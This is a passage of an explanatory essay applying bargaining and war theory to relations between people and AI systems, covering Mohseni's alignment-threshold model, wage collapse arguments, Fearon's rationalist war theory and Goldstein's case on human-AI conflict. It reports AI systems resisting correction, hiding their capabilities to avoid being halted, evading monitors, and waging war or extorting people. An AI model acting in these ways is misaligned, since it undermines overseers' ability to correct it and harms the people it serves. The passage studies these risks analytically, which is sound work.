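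Mohseni also ran the model with thousands of combinations of parameter values. Where independence, bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict were all high, the median threshold was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. So if the AI's goals weren't insatiable, people would still usually need it to care about them somewhat, but they wouldn't need near-perfect alignment.

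People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as consume what it produces. An AI with a modest goal could give them all the goods they wanted with little loss to that goal, and still resist correction. The better their oversight works, the more the AI loses by accepting it. Suppose people value control as much as consumption and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If full control lets people correct the AI half the time, it will accept this only if its care for people is at least 0.5. If full control lets them always correct it, the minimum rises to 0.67.

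Developers may also train an AI to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as people's ratings of its work. If its care is 0.9 but half of what it cares about is unrelated to human welfare, it bargains like one whose care is 0.82.

### Which AI systems would spread

Even if developers built a caring AI, other versions might replace it. Mohseni assumes that each version spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. A caring version that leaves people a quarter of the resources keeps three quarters, while an uncaring version keeps everything unless somebody penalises it. The penalty could be a fine, retirement by the developer, or the loss of customers.

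If monitors catch 60% of uncaring systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 30%, which is more than the 25% that caring systems give up, so the uncaring ones die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the expected penalty is 20% and the uncaring ones take over. Enforcement has to be stricter when caring systems are more generous.

AI systems might also do the monitoring. If the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer uncaring systems as those systems spread. Suppose they catch 60% of uncaring systems when almost every system is caring. Uncaring systems then die out if they start as less than a sixth of the population, and take over if they start as more.

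One very caring AI can't make up for the others. Whatever it gives to people also satisfies other systems that care about them, so each would rather another did the giving. Those that give least also grow fastest. Mohseni proves that if any system with resources falls short of the threshold for a single AI, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that matches life before AI.

This whole argument assumes that AI systems that keep more for themselves spread more. At present, developers choose which models to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and they could choose caring ones. The assumption would be more realistic if AI systems owned what they earned, as they would under Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

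### Whether people will keep something to sell

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at every task, because computing power will always be limited. In Smith's example, an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor provides only $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in engineering, so it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith thinks cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing power.

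As Salib and Goldstein noted, this kind of trade works if the AI is short of chips but not if it is short of energy. It also lasts only if the AI always has a valuable use for more chips. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It never runs out of primes to look for, so if it is short of chips, it can gain by paying people to maintain its servers, however clever it becomes. People might also remain better than AI at a few things, such as delicate work with their hands.

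People may also find new kinds of work, as they have before. Most people once farmed, later many worked in factories, and most now work in services, including jobs such as dance therapist that didn't exist in 1950. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may never become fully independent. But the economist Anton Korinek points out in *The economics of transformative AI* that no economic law guarantees new tasks for people. He thinks technology created jobs in the past because human labour was the bottleneck. An AI that could learn any job could learn the new jobs too.

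Comparative advantage shows that people can add something, but not that they can live on what they are paid. In Mohseni's model, trade alone can keep people at their old position only if their help is worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need. If their help adds 5% to the AI's output and they need a quarter of the resources, trade isn't enough. Horses could still pull carts after the motor car arrived, but people had better uses for the city land and labour that horses required. Smith accepts that the same could happen to people if AI drove up the price of energy so far that they couldn't afford food.

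Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how wages could collapse in a standard model of the economy. Output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and machines (K), and land (W):

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AI systems can do every job, building more of them has the same effect as adding workers. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, land stays fixed, and land's share of output, c, is 0.2. The wage then falls to about a quarter of its old level, and technology would have to become four times as productive to prevent that fall.

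Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because there are physical limits to how productive technology can become. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, since some workers would starve and labour would become scarcer. With AI workers, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI system that does the same job. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might not pay enough to feed them. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling this low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

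The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he finds that average wages end up higher than before AI could do all work. People can still earn money by doing work that would otherwise use computing power, and a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. But comparative advantage doesn't reserve any essential work for people in the long run, because growth would stall if the economy relied on the fixed amount of work they could do.

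But the economy grows so much that wages become a tiny part of it. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴. With those figures, eight billion people would earn less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income. His results differ from Barnett's largely because he assumes that computing resources can grow without limit, while fixed supplies of land and energy are central to Barnett's argument.

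A tiny share of resources could still be enough for people to live better than before. In Mohseni's model, an AI that made resources a hundred times as productive would reduce the share people need to 1%, and human help worth 2% of the AI's output could then pay for that share. Whether trade can protect people therefore depends on whether the value of their help to AI falls faster than the amount of resources they need.

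People can also live on income other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, partly through income from investments. They wrote this on the blog of Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in automation. But investments can support only people who own them or receive a share through taxes or charity, and the owners must be able to keep them. Smith's argument also assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits. In his 2026 repost, he says his case was always conditional and supports some legal limit on data centres so that AI doesn't take too much of the land and energy people need.

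### Whether an AI that needs nothing would leave people alone

Barnett argues in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them. He points out that hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, but might if they ran the world's major governments. In the same way, as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AI systems but less useful.

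People harm wild animals without having anything against them, for example by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons why AI systems might treat people better than people treat wild animals. People can negotiate and make agreements. They might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up. And today's AI systems might support a norm against harming weaker agents, because they could be the weaker ones when more advanced systems arrive.

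A critic in the same discussion replied that AI systems indifferent to people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. The systems could offer people a deal to avoid a fight, but it would amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse as people had less to offer. Barnett doubted that even this would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, but he said he hadn't fully defended this view.

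In Mohseni's model, if AI multiplies total wealth by s, people are still worse off when their share of the resources falls below 1/s. But he agrees with Barnett that if an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people keep what they had before AI, even if bargaining fails and the AI neither needs them nor cares about them. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether AI systems will want the same land, energy and materials as people.

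### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends most on AIs having insatiable goals. More resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but many goals have an end. Researchers could give AI agents more resources than their task requires and see whether they stop when it is done or keep acquiring more, though the results might not hold for much more capable systems. Even if most systems have modest goals, a few with open-ended ones could come to matter more if systems that keep more resources spread faster. It also matters how far technology can reduce the land and energy that people need for a good life.

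Mohseni also assumes, rather than derives from the model, that people's leverage will fall. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power AI uses still requires people, to see whether AI is becoming independent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models at once. This makes it cheaper to replace human work, but it doesn't refute Smith, whose argument depends on what else the chips could do. It would be stronger evidence if AI companies needed fewer and fewer people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, even as new kinds of work appeared.

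Capability tests may be less informative than they seem. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would gain by appearing weaker, even if it cared about people. Mohseni proves that all highly capable systems would hide their abilities when hiding is easy enough and such systems are not too common. Language models can already deliberately underperform on tests when prompted or trained to. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

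The losses people can impose on AI might not shrink relative to its output. A threat to destroy one data centre matters less as the AI economy grows, but a threat to stop a third of all chip production grows with whatever the chips produce. The force of such a threat depends on whether people could still carry it out against systems much more capable than themselves. Realistic shutdown exercises, especially ones without help from AI, could provide evidence of this. Mohseni wants people to preserve this ability, and to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the move to independent AI, because a promise alone doesn't ensure that an AI that expects to grow stronger will keep today's bargain.

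## Why parties fight when a deal would leave both better off

War destroys land, goods and lives that both sides value, so however it ends, both would have done better to agree on the same result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that an explanation of war between rational states has to show what prevents such an agreement. Some popular explanations don't do this. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting doesn't explain why they would turn down a deal that spares them the destruction, and neither does the possibility that each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses. The risk that a stronger party will later break the deal could explain it, and people who study war have long worried about this.

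### The deals that beat war

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both, though they may disagree about which of these splits is fair.

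Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c is each side's cost, it runs from

p − c_A to p + c_B.

The width of the bargaining range is what the two sides together would lose by fighting, here 0.2. A change in relative strength moves the range but doesn't close it. If A's chance of winning were 80%, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. In the bargaining theory described earlier, war is the disagreement point and the 0.2 that fighting would waste is the gain from a deal.

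The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the stakes can be divided, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If both sides dislike risk, the range of deals they prefer to war is wider, and it exists even if war costs nothing. A leader who preferred an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half could refuse every deal, but Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

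### Secrets and bluffs

Two sides can fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range if they disagree about who would win a fight. In another of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both. But if both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

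Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. Both governments could have gained by comparing what they knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

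War can also break out when the sides agree on the odds but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight over. A still has a 60% chance of winning. B's cost of war is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A would demand 0.7 if it knew the cost was 0.1, and 0.9 if it knew the cost was 0.3.

If A demands 0.7, B accepts whether its cost of war is high or low. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is high but fights if it is low, and war is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the expected value of demanding 0.9 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is more than 0.7, so A demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

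A can't learn how bad B would find a war by asking, because B would give whichever answer led A to demand less. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders had been expecting bluster from St Petersburg and took little notice. Germany's chancellor was also hiding how firmly he supported Austria, because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may be why Britain's foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time it was harder for anyone to back down.

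A threat is easier to believe if a bluffing state would not want to make it. To make their threats believable, leaders can mobilise troops, sign alliances or stake their reputation at home. But mobilising troops is convincing partly because it creates a danger of war, so an attempt to prevent a misunderstanding can start the fighting.

### Whether a better procedure could keep the peace

Economists found a similar problem in ordinary trade. Suppose a seller knows the lowest price she would take for a painting, a buyer knows the most he would pay, and neither knows the other's figure. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the possible figures overlap, so that a sale might or might not benefit both, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would gain. The theorem assumes that either can walk away and that nobody subsidises the deal.

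When two people bargain over a painting, the buyer gains by pretending to want it less than he does, and the seller by pretending to value it more. A bargaining procedure could reward them for honesty, but if it always produced a sale when the buyer valued the painting more than the seller did, the rewards would cost more than the sales brought in. If the value each places on the painting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, even the best procedure misses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25.

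According to *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), whether diplomats face the same limit depends on what each side is hiding. If each side hides only its cost of fighting, a mediator can guarantee peace by dividing the stakes in proportion to strength. In the territory example, A would get 0.6 and B 0.4. Each side would expect the same share from a war but would also have to bear the cost of fighting, so each accepts the division, whatever its cost. The 40% risk of war arose because A could make a final demand and take the chance that B would refuse.

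If each side's strength is private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the parties can sign a binding treaty. Suppose that two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time, evenly matched sides have equal chances, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength has a 70% chance of winning on average, so war is worth 0.6 to it. Two strong sides would therefore want 1.2 between them, which is more than the prize is worth.

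If a mediator gave more to whichever side is strong, weak sides would claim to be strong too. If the talks never end in war, exaggerating carries no risk, so a strong side can't expect a larger share than a weak one. The two sides can't both expect more than half, so at least one expects half or less, and that side would rather fight when it is strong. A mediator can keep weak sides honest only by making a claim of strength carry some risk of war.

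The result also depends on war doing each side fairly little harm. If fighting reduced each side's payoff in the example by 0.2 or more, an even split would satisfy strong sides too.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

Private information is a poor explanation for some wars. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although a few years of fighting usually give enemies a good understanding of each other's strength and resolve. Before the Second World War, Britain was very unsure what Hitler wanted, but it went to war after becoming more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

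Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if one is growing stronger. Suppose they must divide one unit in each of two periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 units once, and the winner keeps everything that remains. The rising side has a 30% chance of winning in the first period and a 90% chance in the second.

If the declining side fights now, it has a 70% chance of getting both units, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, the rising side could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 0.2 for the declining side. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so the declining side attacks.

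A deal that gave the declining side 1.4 and the rising side 0.6 would be better for both than war now, which is worth only 0.5 to the rising side. But the rising side would have to hand over the whole first unit and then accept 0.6 of the second, when it could by then get 0.8 by force. Both sides know it would break that promise. This commitment problem can arise even if neither side misjudges the other or is unusually greedy. As Fearon notes, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

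Powell found that one condition explains this case and several others, including models of coups and long civil wars. Fighting is unavoidable when the amount that the rising side can secure by force grows by more than a war now would waste. In the example, this amount grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while a war would waste 0.2. The danger therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If the rising side's chance of winning went up only to 60%, the declining side could still get 0.3 in the second period by fighting. With the whole first unit as well, it would have at least 1.3, so it would no longer gain by attacking.

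A longer future can make this problem worse. Fearon's own model has no fixed last period, and the rising side makes the demands. Writing δ for the chance that each period leads to another, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the declining side's cost of war. As δ gets closer to 1, the left side grows and the right side shrinks towards zero. When Rose and Bill were deciding whether to exchange caps, a better chance of meeting again made cooperation easier. With a power shift, it means more periods in which the declining side would have to live on bad terms.

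Fear of a power shift helped cause the First World War. German leaders expected Russia's army to keep growing, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. But the fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

A concession can also create the power shift. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the advantage the islands gave him to demand more, and the two countries fought a destructive war. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to stay away. A series of small payments for short truces may keep the peace if power increases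 smoothly with wealth, but not if a single hill or island sharply changes the odds of winning.

An advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win 75% of the time if it attacked first but only 45% of the time if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. A would then attack unless it got at least 65%, and B would attack unless it got at least 45%. These add up to 110%, so any split leaves at least one side tempted to attack. Fearon thinks the advantage is rarely this large, but a smaller one still narrows the range of safe deals and makes other causes of war more dangerous.

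### When the stakes can't be divided

Some stakes, such as a throne, can't be divided between two claimants. Fearon accepted that this could in principle explain a war, but he thought it seldom did, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. War over something that can't be divided is a kind of lottery that also harms both sides. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a shrine worth 1 to each side, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both prefer it.

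If B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it will fight unless something forces it to accept the result. A would do the same if it lost. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Ord's proposed coin toss between two people with separate projects, and Tomasik's idea that agents with increasing returns could draw lots, also depend on the loser having to accept the result. People may also refuse to draw lots for something sacred. Baliga and Sjöström mention pride and ideology as reasons, and better enforcement wouldn't remove these because they are objections to the procedure itself.

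### What people do in experiments

Historians can rarely tell how much weight a leader gave to the future, so Tingley tested Fearon's model in a laboratory, where he could set the chance of another round (*The Dark Side of the Future*, 2011). In each round, one student proposed how to split one unit and another accepted or rejected the offer. If the offer was rejected, each student lost 0.2 units, and the winner of a lottery between them took the whole unit in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% after that.

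Each round had a 30% chance of leading to another for 36 of the students, and a 70% chance for another 36. According to the model, responders in the 70% group should reject every first offer, because another round is likely and they would be much weaker in it. Responders in the 30% group should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

After the students had gained some experience, responders rejected 51% of first offers when the future was short and 63% when it was long. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Among offers of at least half, they rejected 45% and 61%, a significant difference, and the evidence was stronger for offers of 0.7 or more.

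The direction of the effect supports Fearon, but the rates are far from what his model predicts. Many responders accepted offers in the game with the long future, where the model predicts they would reject every offer. The many rejections in the other game are easier to explain, because proposers there offered only 0.63 on average, which often gave responders good reason to refuse. The average offer had risen from 0.56 as proposers gained experience, so they seem to have been slowly learning what responders would accept.

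In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the two main causes of conflict, commitment problems and private information. Conflict became much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, it made no significant difference whether players also had private information. This suggests that a power shift can cause conflict without private information, but it doesn't show that private information is harmless when power is stable. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) also reports that people reject offers in response to shifts in bargaining power, based on two experiments that measured emotional arousal through the skin.

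However, people sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* describes an experiment in which participants often stuck to the result of a non-binding procedure for settling a conflict, even though an unhappy party could have started a fight. Powell's lottery might therefore work among people with some sense of obligation. The stakes in all these experiments were small compared with those of a war, and none of the experiments tested what an AI system would do.

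### Whether humans and AI systems would fight

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights relied on trade being worth more than a surprise attack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model and argues that both kinds of bargaining failure are especially likely between humans and AI systems. He considers much the same kind of systems as in his work with Salib, ones that are misaligned and strategic and have roughly human-level power. They could fight a war without a government of their own. For example, a group of systems inside a country could start a civil war, or a very large corporation run by AI systems could come to rival a state.

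Humans and AI systems would each find it hard to estimate the other's strength. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI systems to learn from. People can't easily see how an AI system plans to reach its goals, and the system may behave differently in a new setting than it did in testing. Two sides that are unsure who would win can still reach a deal if they agree on the odds, but Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree. They may analyse evidence in very different ways, and people who think of AI systems as mere tools may assume that humans are certain to win.

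Power would also probably shift fast. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and systems that help build their successors could speed this up. Humans would then be the declining side in the two-period example. Some of the most important bargains would also shift power. An AI system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. It is hard to find a compromise on either question that leaves the balance of power unchanged.

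Goldstein adds a reason why a war might escalate. Armies have often limited their wars by not crossing conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these lines focal points, meaning options so obvious that each side expects the other to choose them. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it is confident that the other will, as in the stag hunts described earlier.

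Focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. A government may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Their data centers may also be inside human cities, so people couldn't attack the data centers without endangering the cities.

Goldstein proposes several remedies:

- **To reduce disagreement about strength,** people could measure AI capabilities better, study how AI systems reach their decisions, run war games, and design systems that analyse evidence much as humans do.
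- **To prevent sudden power shifts,** they could limit how fast capabilities grow and how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.
- **To create focal points,** they could separate civilian from military AI systems, or give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.
- **To make peace more attractive,** they could trade with AI systems that hold property and contract rights, and either admit them to democracies or help them to form a democratic state.

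The limit on growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, and a rising side could have reason to accept it. In the two-period example, war now is worth 0.5 to the rising side. With its later chance of winning capped at 60%, it could hand over the whole first unit, keep the peace and still get up to 0.7 in the second period. But the rising side must be unable to remove the cap once it is stronger, and the other side must be able to check that the cap is working.

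Some of the other remedies could backfire. Better measurement helps when the two sides disagree about who would win today, but both sides could also learn from it that power is about to shift, which is when Fearon's model predicts an attack. A territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also a base from which to grow stronger, as in Ethelred's trap. The case for democracy rests on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. That finding comes entirely from human states, and Goldstein himself warns that the institutions that keep peace between humans may not work between humans and AI.

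One objection to this approach is that a vastly superior AI wouldn't need to bargain. Goldstein accepts this and excludes such systems, comparing them to people who step on anthills without negotiating with the ants. In Fearon's model, a bargaining range would still exist, but it would offer humans very little. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would use up AI resources worth only 0.5% of what was at stake, it would insist on at least 98.5%, leaving humans at most 1.5%. The AI might lose more from even a short negotiation than from the war.

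Goldstein's remedies need AI systems to stay at roughly human-level power for some time, because people would have to agree on a territory, change their constitutions and build a record of peaceful trade. The faster AI systems improve, the greater the danger of a preventive war and the less time people have to take these steps.

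## Whether the parties can settle on the same deal

Two sides can fail to agree even when neither is hiding anything and the balance of power is stable. In the territorial dispute described earlier, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the land is better for both sides than war. Suppose both know this, and a court would enforce whatever split they chose. A might still hold out for 0.65 while B holds out for 0.45 for itself. Each would rather accept the other's demand than fight, but the demands add up to 1.1, which is more than all the land. If neither gives way, they go to war and lose the 0.2 that any of these deals would have saved.

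The selection problem is that many deals are better than fighting, but each favours someone, and parties who insist on incompatible deals get none of them. The Nash bargaining solution picks out a single deal, but that only helps if both sides accept Nash's rule.

### Rival ideas of a fair deal

Suppose two players each choose a concert, and they enjoy it only if they choose the same one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

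| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | First 4, second 1 | 0 each |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0 each | 2 each |

Three reasonable rules lead to three different plans. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, 5 against 4. Splitting the payoff equally favors Stravinsky, which gives each party 2. Maximizing Nash's product, the two payoffs multiplied together, favors a coin toss between the concerts. Each concert alone has a product of 4 (4 × 1 for Bach and 2 × 2 for Stravinsky), while the coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5.

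Some bargains avoid this problem. If choosing Bach gave the two players 3 and 2 and choosing Stravinsky gave them 2 and 3, a fair coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average and would satisfy any impartial rule. Impartial rules also exclude some demands. If one plan gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, the second player would prefer the second plan, but its total is lower, its split is less equal, and its worst-off player gets less.

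Stastny and colleagues tested how well agents cooperate when developers train them separately, sometimes with different ideas of fairness. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In a repeated version of the concert game and a coin game with unequal prizes, cooperation fell slightly between separately trained agents with the same fairness rule, and sharply between agents with different rules.

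In the unequal coin game, players collect some coins by stepping on them together, but one player gains more from these than the other. Each can also take certain coins alone. The players' combined gain is greatest if they always collect together. An agent that dislikes inequality would instead let the player who gains less take some coins alone, but an agent with a different rule could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

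The scores run from 0, for no cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under one of the two rules. Pairs in which both agents maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs in which both penalised inequality scored 0.95. When the first agent maximised the total and the second penalised inequality, the pair scored only 0.12. When the agents swapped rules, the pair scored 0.92, probably because each was following the rule that suited the other.

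Stastny and colleagues then built "norm-adaptive" agents, which have a list of acceptable fairness rules. If the partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it still classes as cheating. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when only the second agent could switch rules, and to 0.91 when only the first or both could.

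A flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. If the first player will accept either concert and the second will accept only Stravinsky, they both go to Stravinsky. Every developer therefore has a reason to train a stubborn agent and let others train flexible ones.

Better design can't fully remove this trade-off. Suppose the first player insists on Bach against a partner that follows the Stravinsky rule. If insisting earned more than 2, the first player would always do it, and the Stravinsky rule wouldn't be an equilibrium. Likewise, the second player can't earn more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. So when two stable rules clash, the players get at most 2 and 1, which is worse than agreeing on either concert. An agent that reaches good deals with every kind of partner has to give up that stability, and other agents can then exploit the agent.

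The agents in these experiments were mostly small neural networks that had access to each other's payoffs, so the scores are a poor guide to how current AI systems would perform. The argument about stubbornness doesn't depend on those details.

### Promises that help and promises that collide

A binding promise can help two parties cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to make such promises. In each round, every agent proposes what it will do, sees what the others propose and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must act as they proposed, but if any agent declines, each chooses freely.

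In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, they learned to cheat. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent cheated.

In a harder game, if only one player gives way, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No deal about a single round helps both players, but when Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which earns each an average of 0.5 per round.

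Both games treat the players alike, so the players had an obvious plan to commit to, and the training environment enforced every promise. The concert game has no such obvious plan, so the parties must choose a deal before promises can secure it.

An agent can also use a promise to force the choice. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units. Each can bind itself in advance to accept no less than 60, or stay flexible and take what it can get:

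| | B commits to 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 60** | A 10, B 10 | A 60, B 40 |
| **A stays flexible** | A 40, B 60 | A 50, B 50 |

Committing is better for A if it thinks the chance that B will also commit is below one in four. If B thinks the same about A, both commit and get 10 each. Each would like to commit first and let the other see it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that speed may not help. If it takes time to verify a commitment, two AI systems could each lock in a demand for 60% before either learns what the other has done.

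The 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining between two agents into two phases. In the first, each agent can make commitments, look for the other's commitments or prepare in other ways. The second begins once each knows which procedure the other will use to bargain. The agents then either settle on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, in which case each does what it said it would do without a deal.

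Agents can avoid some conflicts by making their demands depend on what the other agent would accept. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept this, and otherwise accept no less than half. Two agents with this program could settle on half each, but either would still fight an agent that had committed to demanding 70%.

Alice might even choose not to know what Bob has committed to. If Bob's only reason to commit to a high demand is to influence her, she can discourage him by making sure she won't find out about it. But Bob can do the same, and then if their demands conflict, neither will know beforehand.

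The model in the post leaves out private information and considers only two agents, so reputation plays no role. It also doesn't assume that the agents will predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium. More intelligence might help them find better procedures, but it wouldn't by itself make their demands compatible. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that if AI systems could read each other's decision procedures, they could verify cooperative commitments, but aggressive commitments would also become more credible and so more tempting.

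A reader of the post suggested making commitments less absolute. Each side could demand 51% and destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both did this, each would get 47%, so their conflicting demands would waste 6% of the total instead of all of it. The extra penalty is meant to discourage greed, because without it a side could demand 70% at no risk and still keep 49% if the other stood firm.

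### Threats

Commitments do the most damage when they are promises to hurt someone. In his 1953 paper, Nash let each party choose a threat before bargaining and assumed that both would have to carry out their threats if talks failed. The threats therefore set the disagreement point. If Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units and both have linear utility, Ana's share is

(100 + d_A − d_B) / 2,

where d_A and d_B are what each would get if talks failed. She gains from any threat that would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her.

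In the original example, Ana received 60 because she would get 20 without a deal and Ben would get nothing. If she can threaten an action that would cost her 5 and Ben 30, her share rises to 72.5. If Ben answers with a threat that would cost him 10 and her 25, her share falls to 65.

Both sides in Nash's model foresee how the bargaining will end, so they agree and nobody carries out a threat. But if talks did fail, the two threats would leave Ana with −10 and Ben with −40, wasting 150 units instead of the 80 that would be wasted without threats.

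Threats can also take away all of one side's gains from trade. If Ana could make a threat that would hurt Ben by 80 more than it would hurt her, she would get all 100 units and he would get nothing, which is what he would have had with no deal and no threat. If the threat were larger, he would pay her not to carry it out.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill see threats as a serious danger to their hopes for trade between moral views. In one example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, he is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. This reverses Ord's trade between Victoria and Paul, because the difference in values that let Victoria secure an improvement at little sacrifice now makes it easy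 for Alice to threaten harm.

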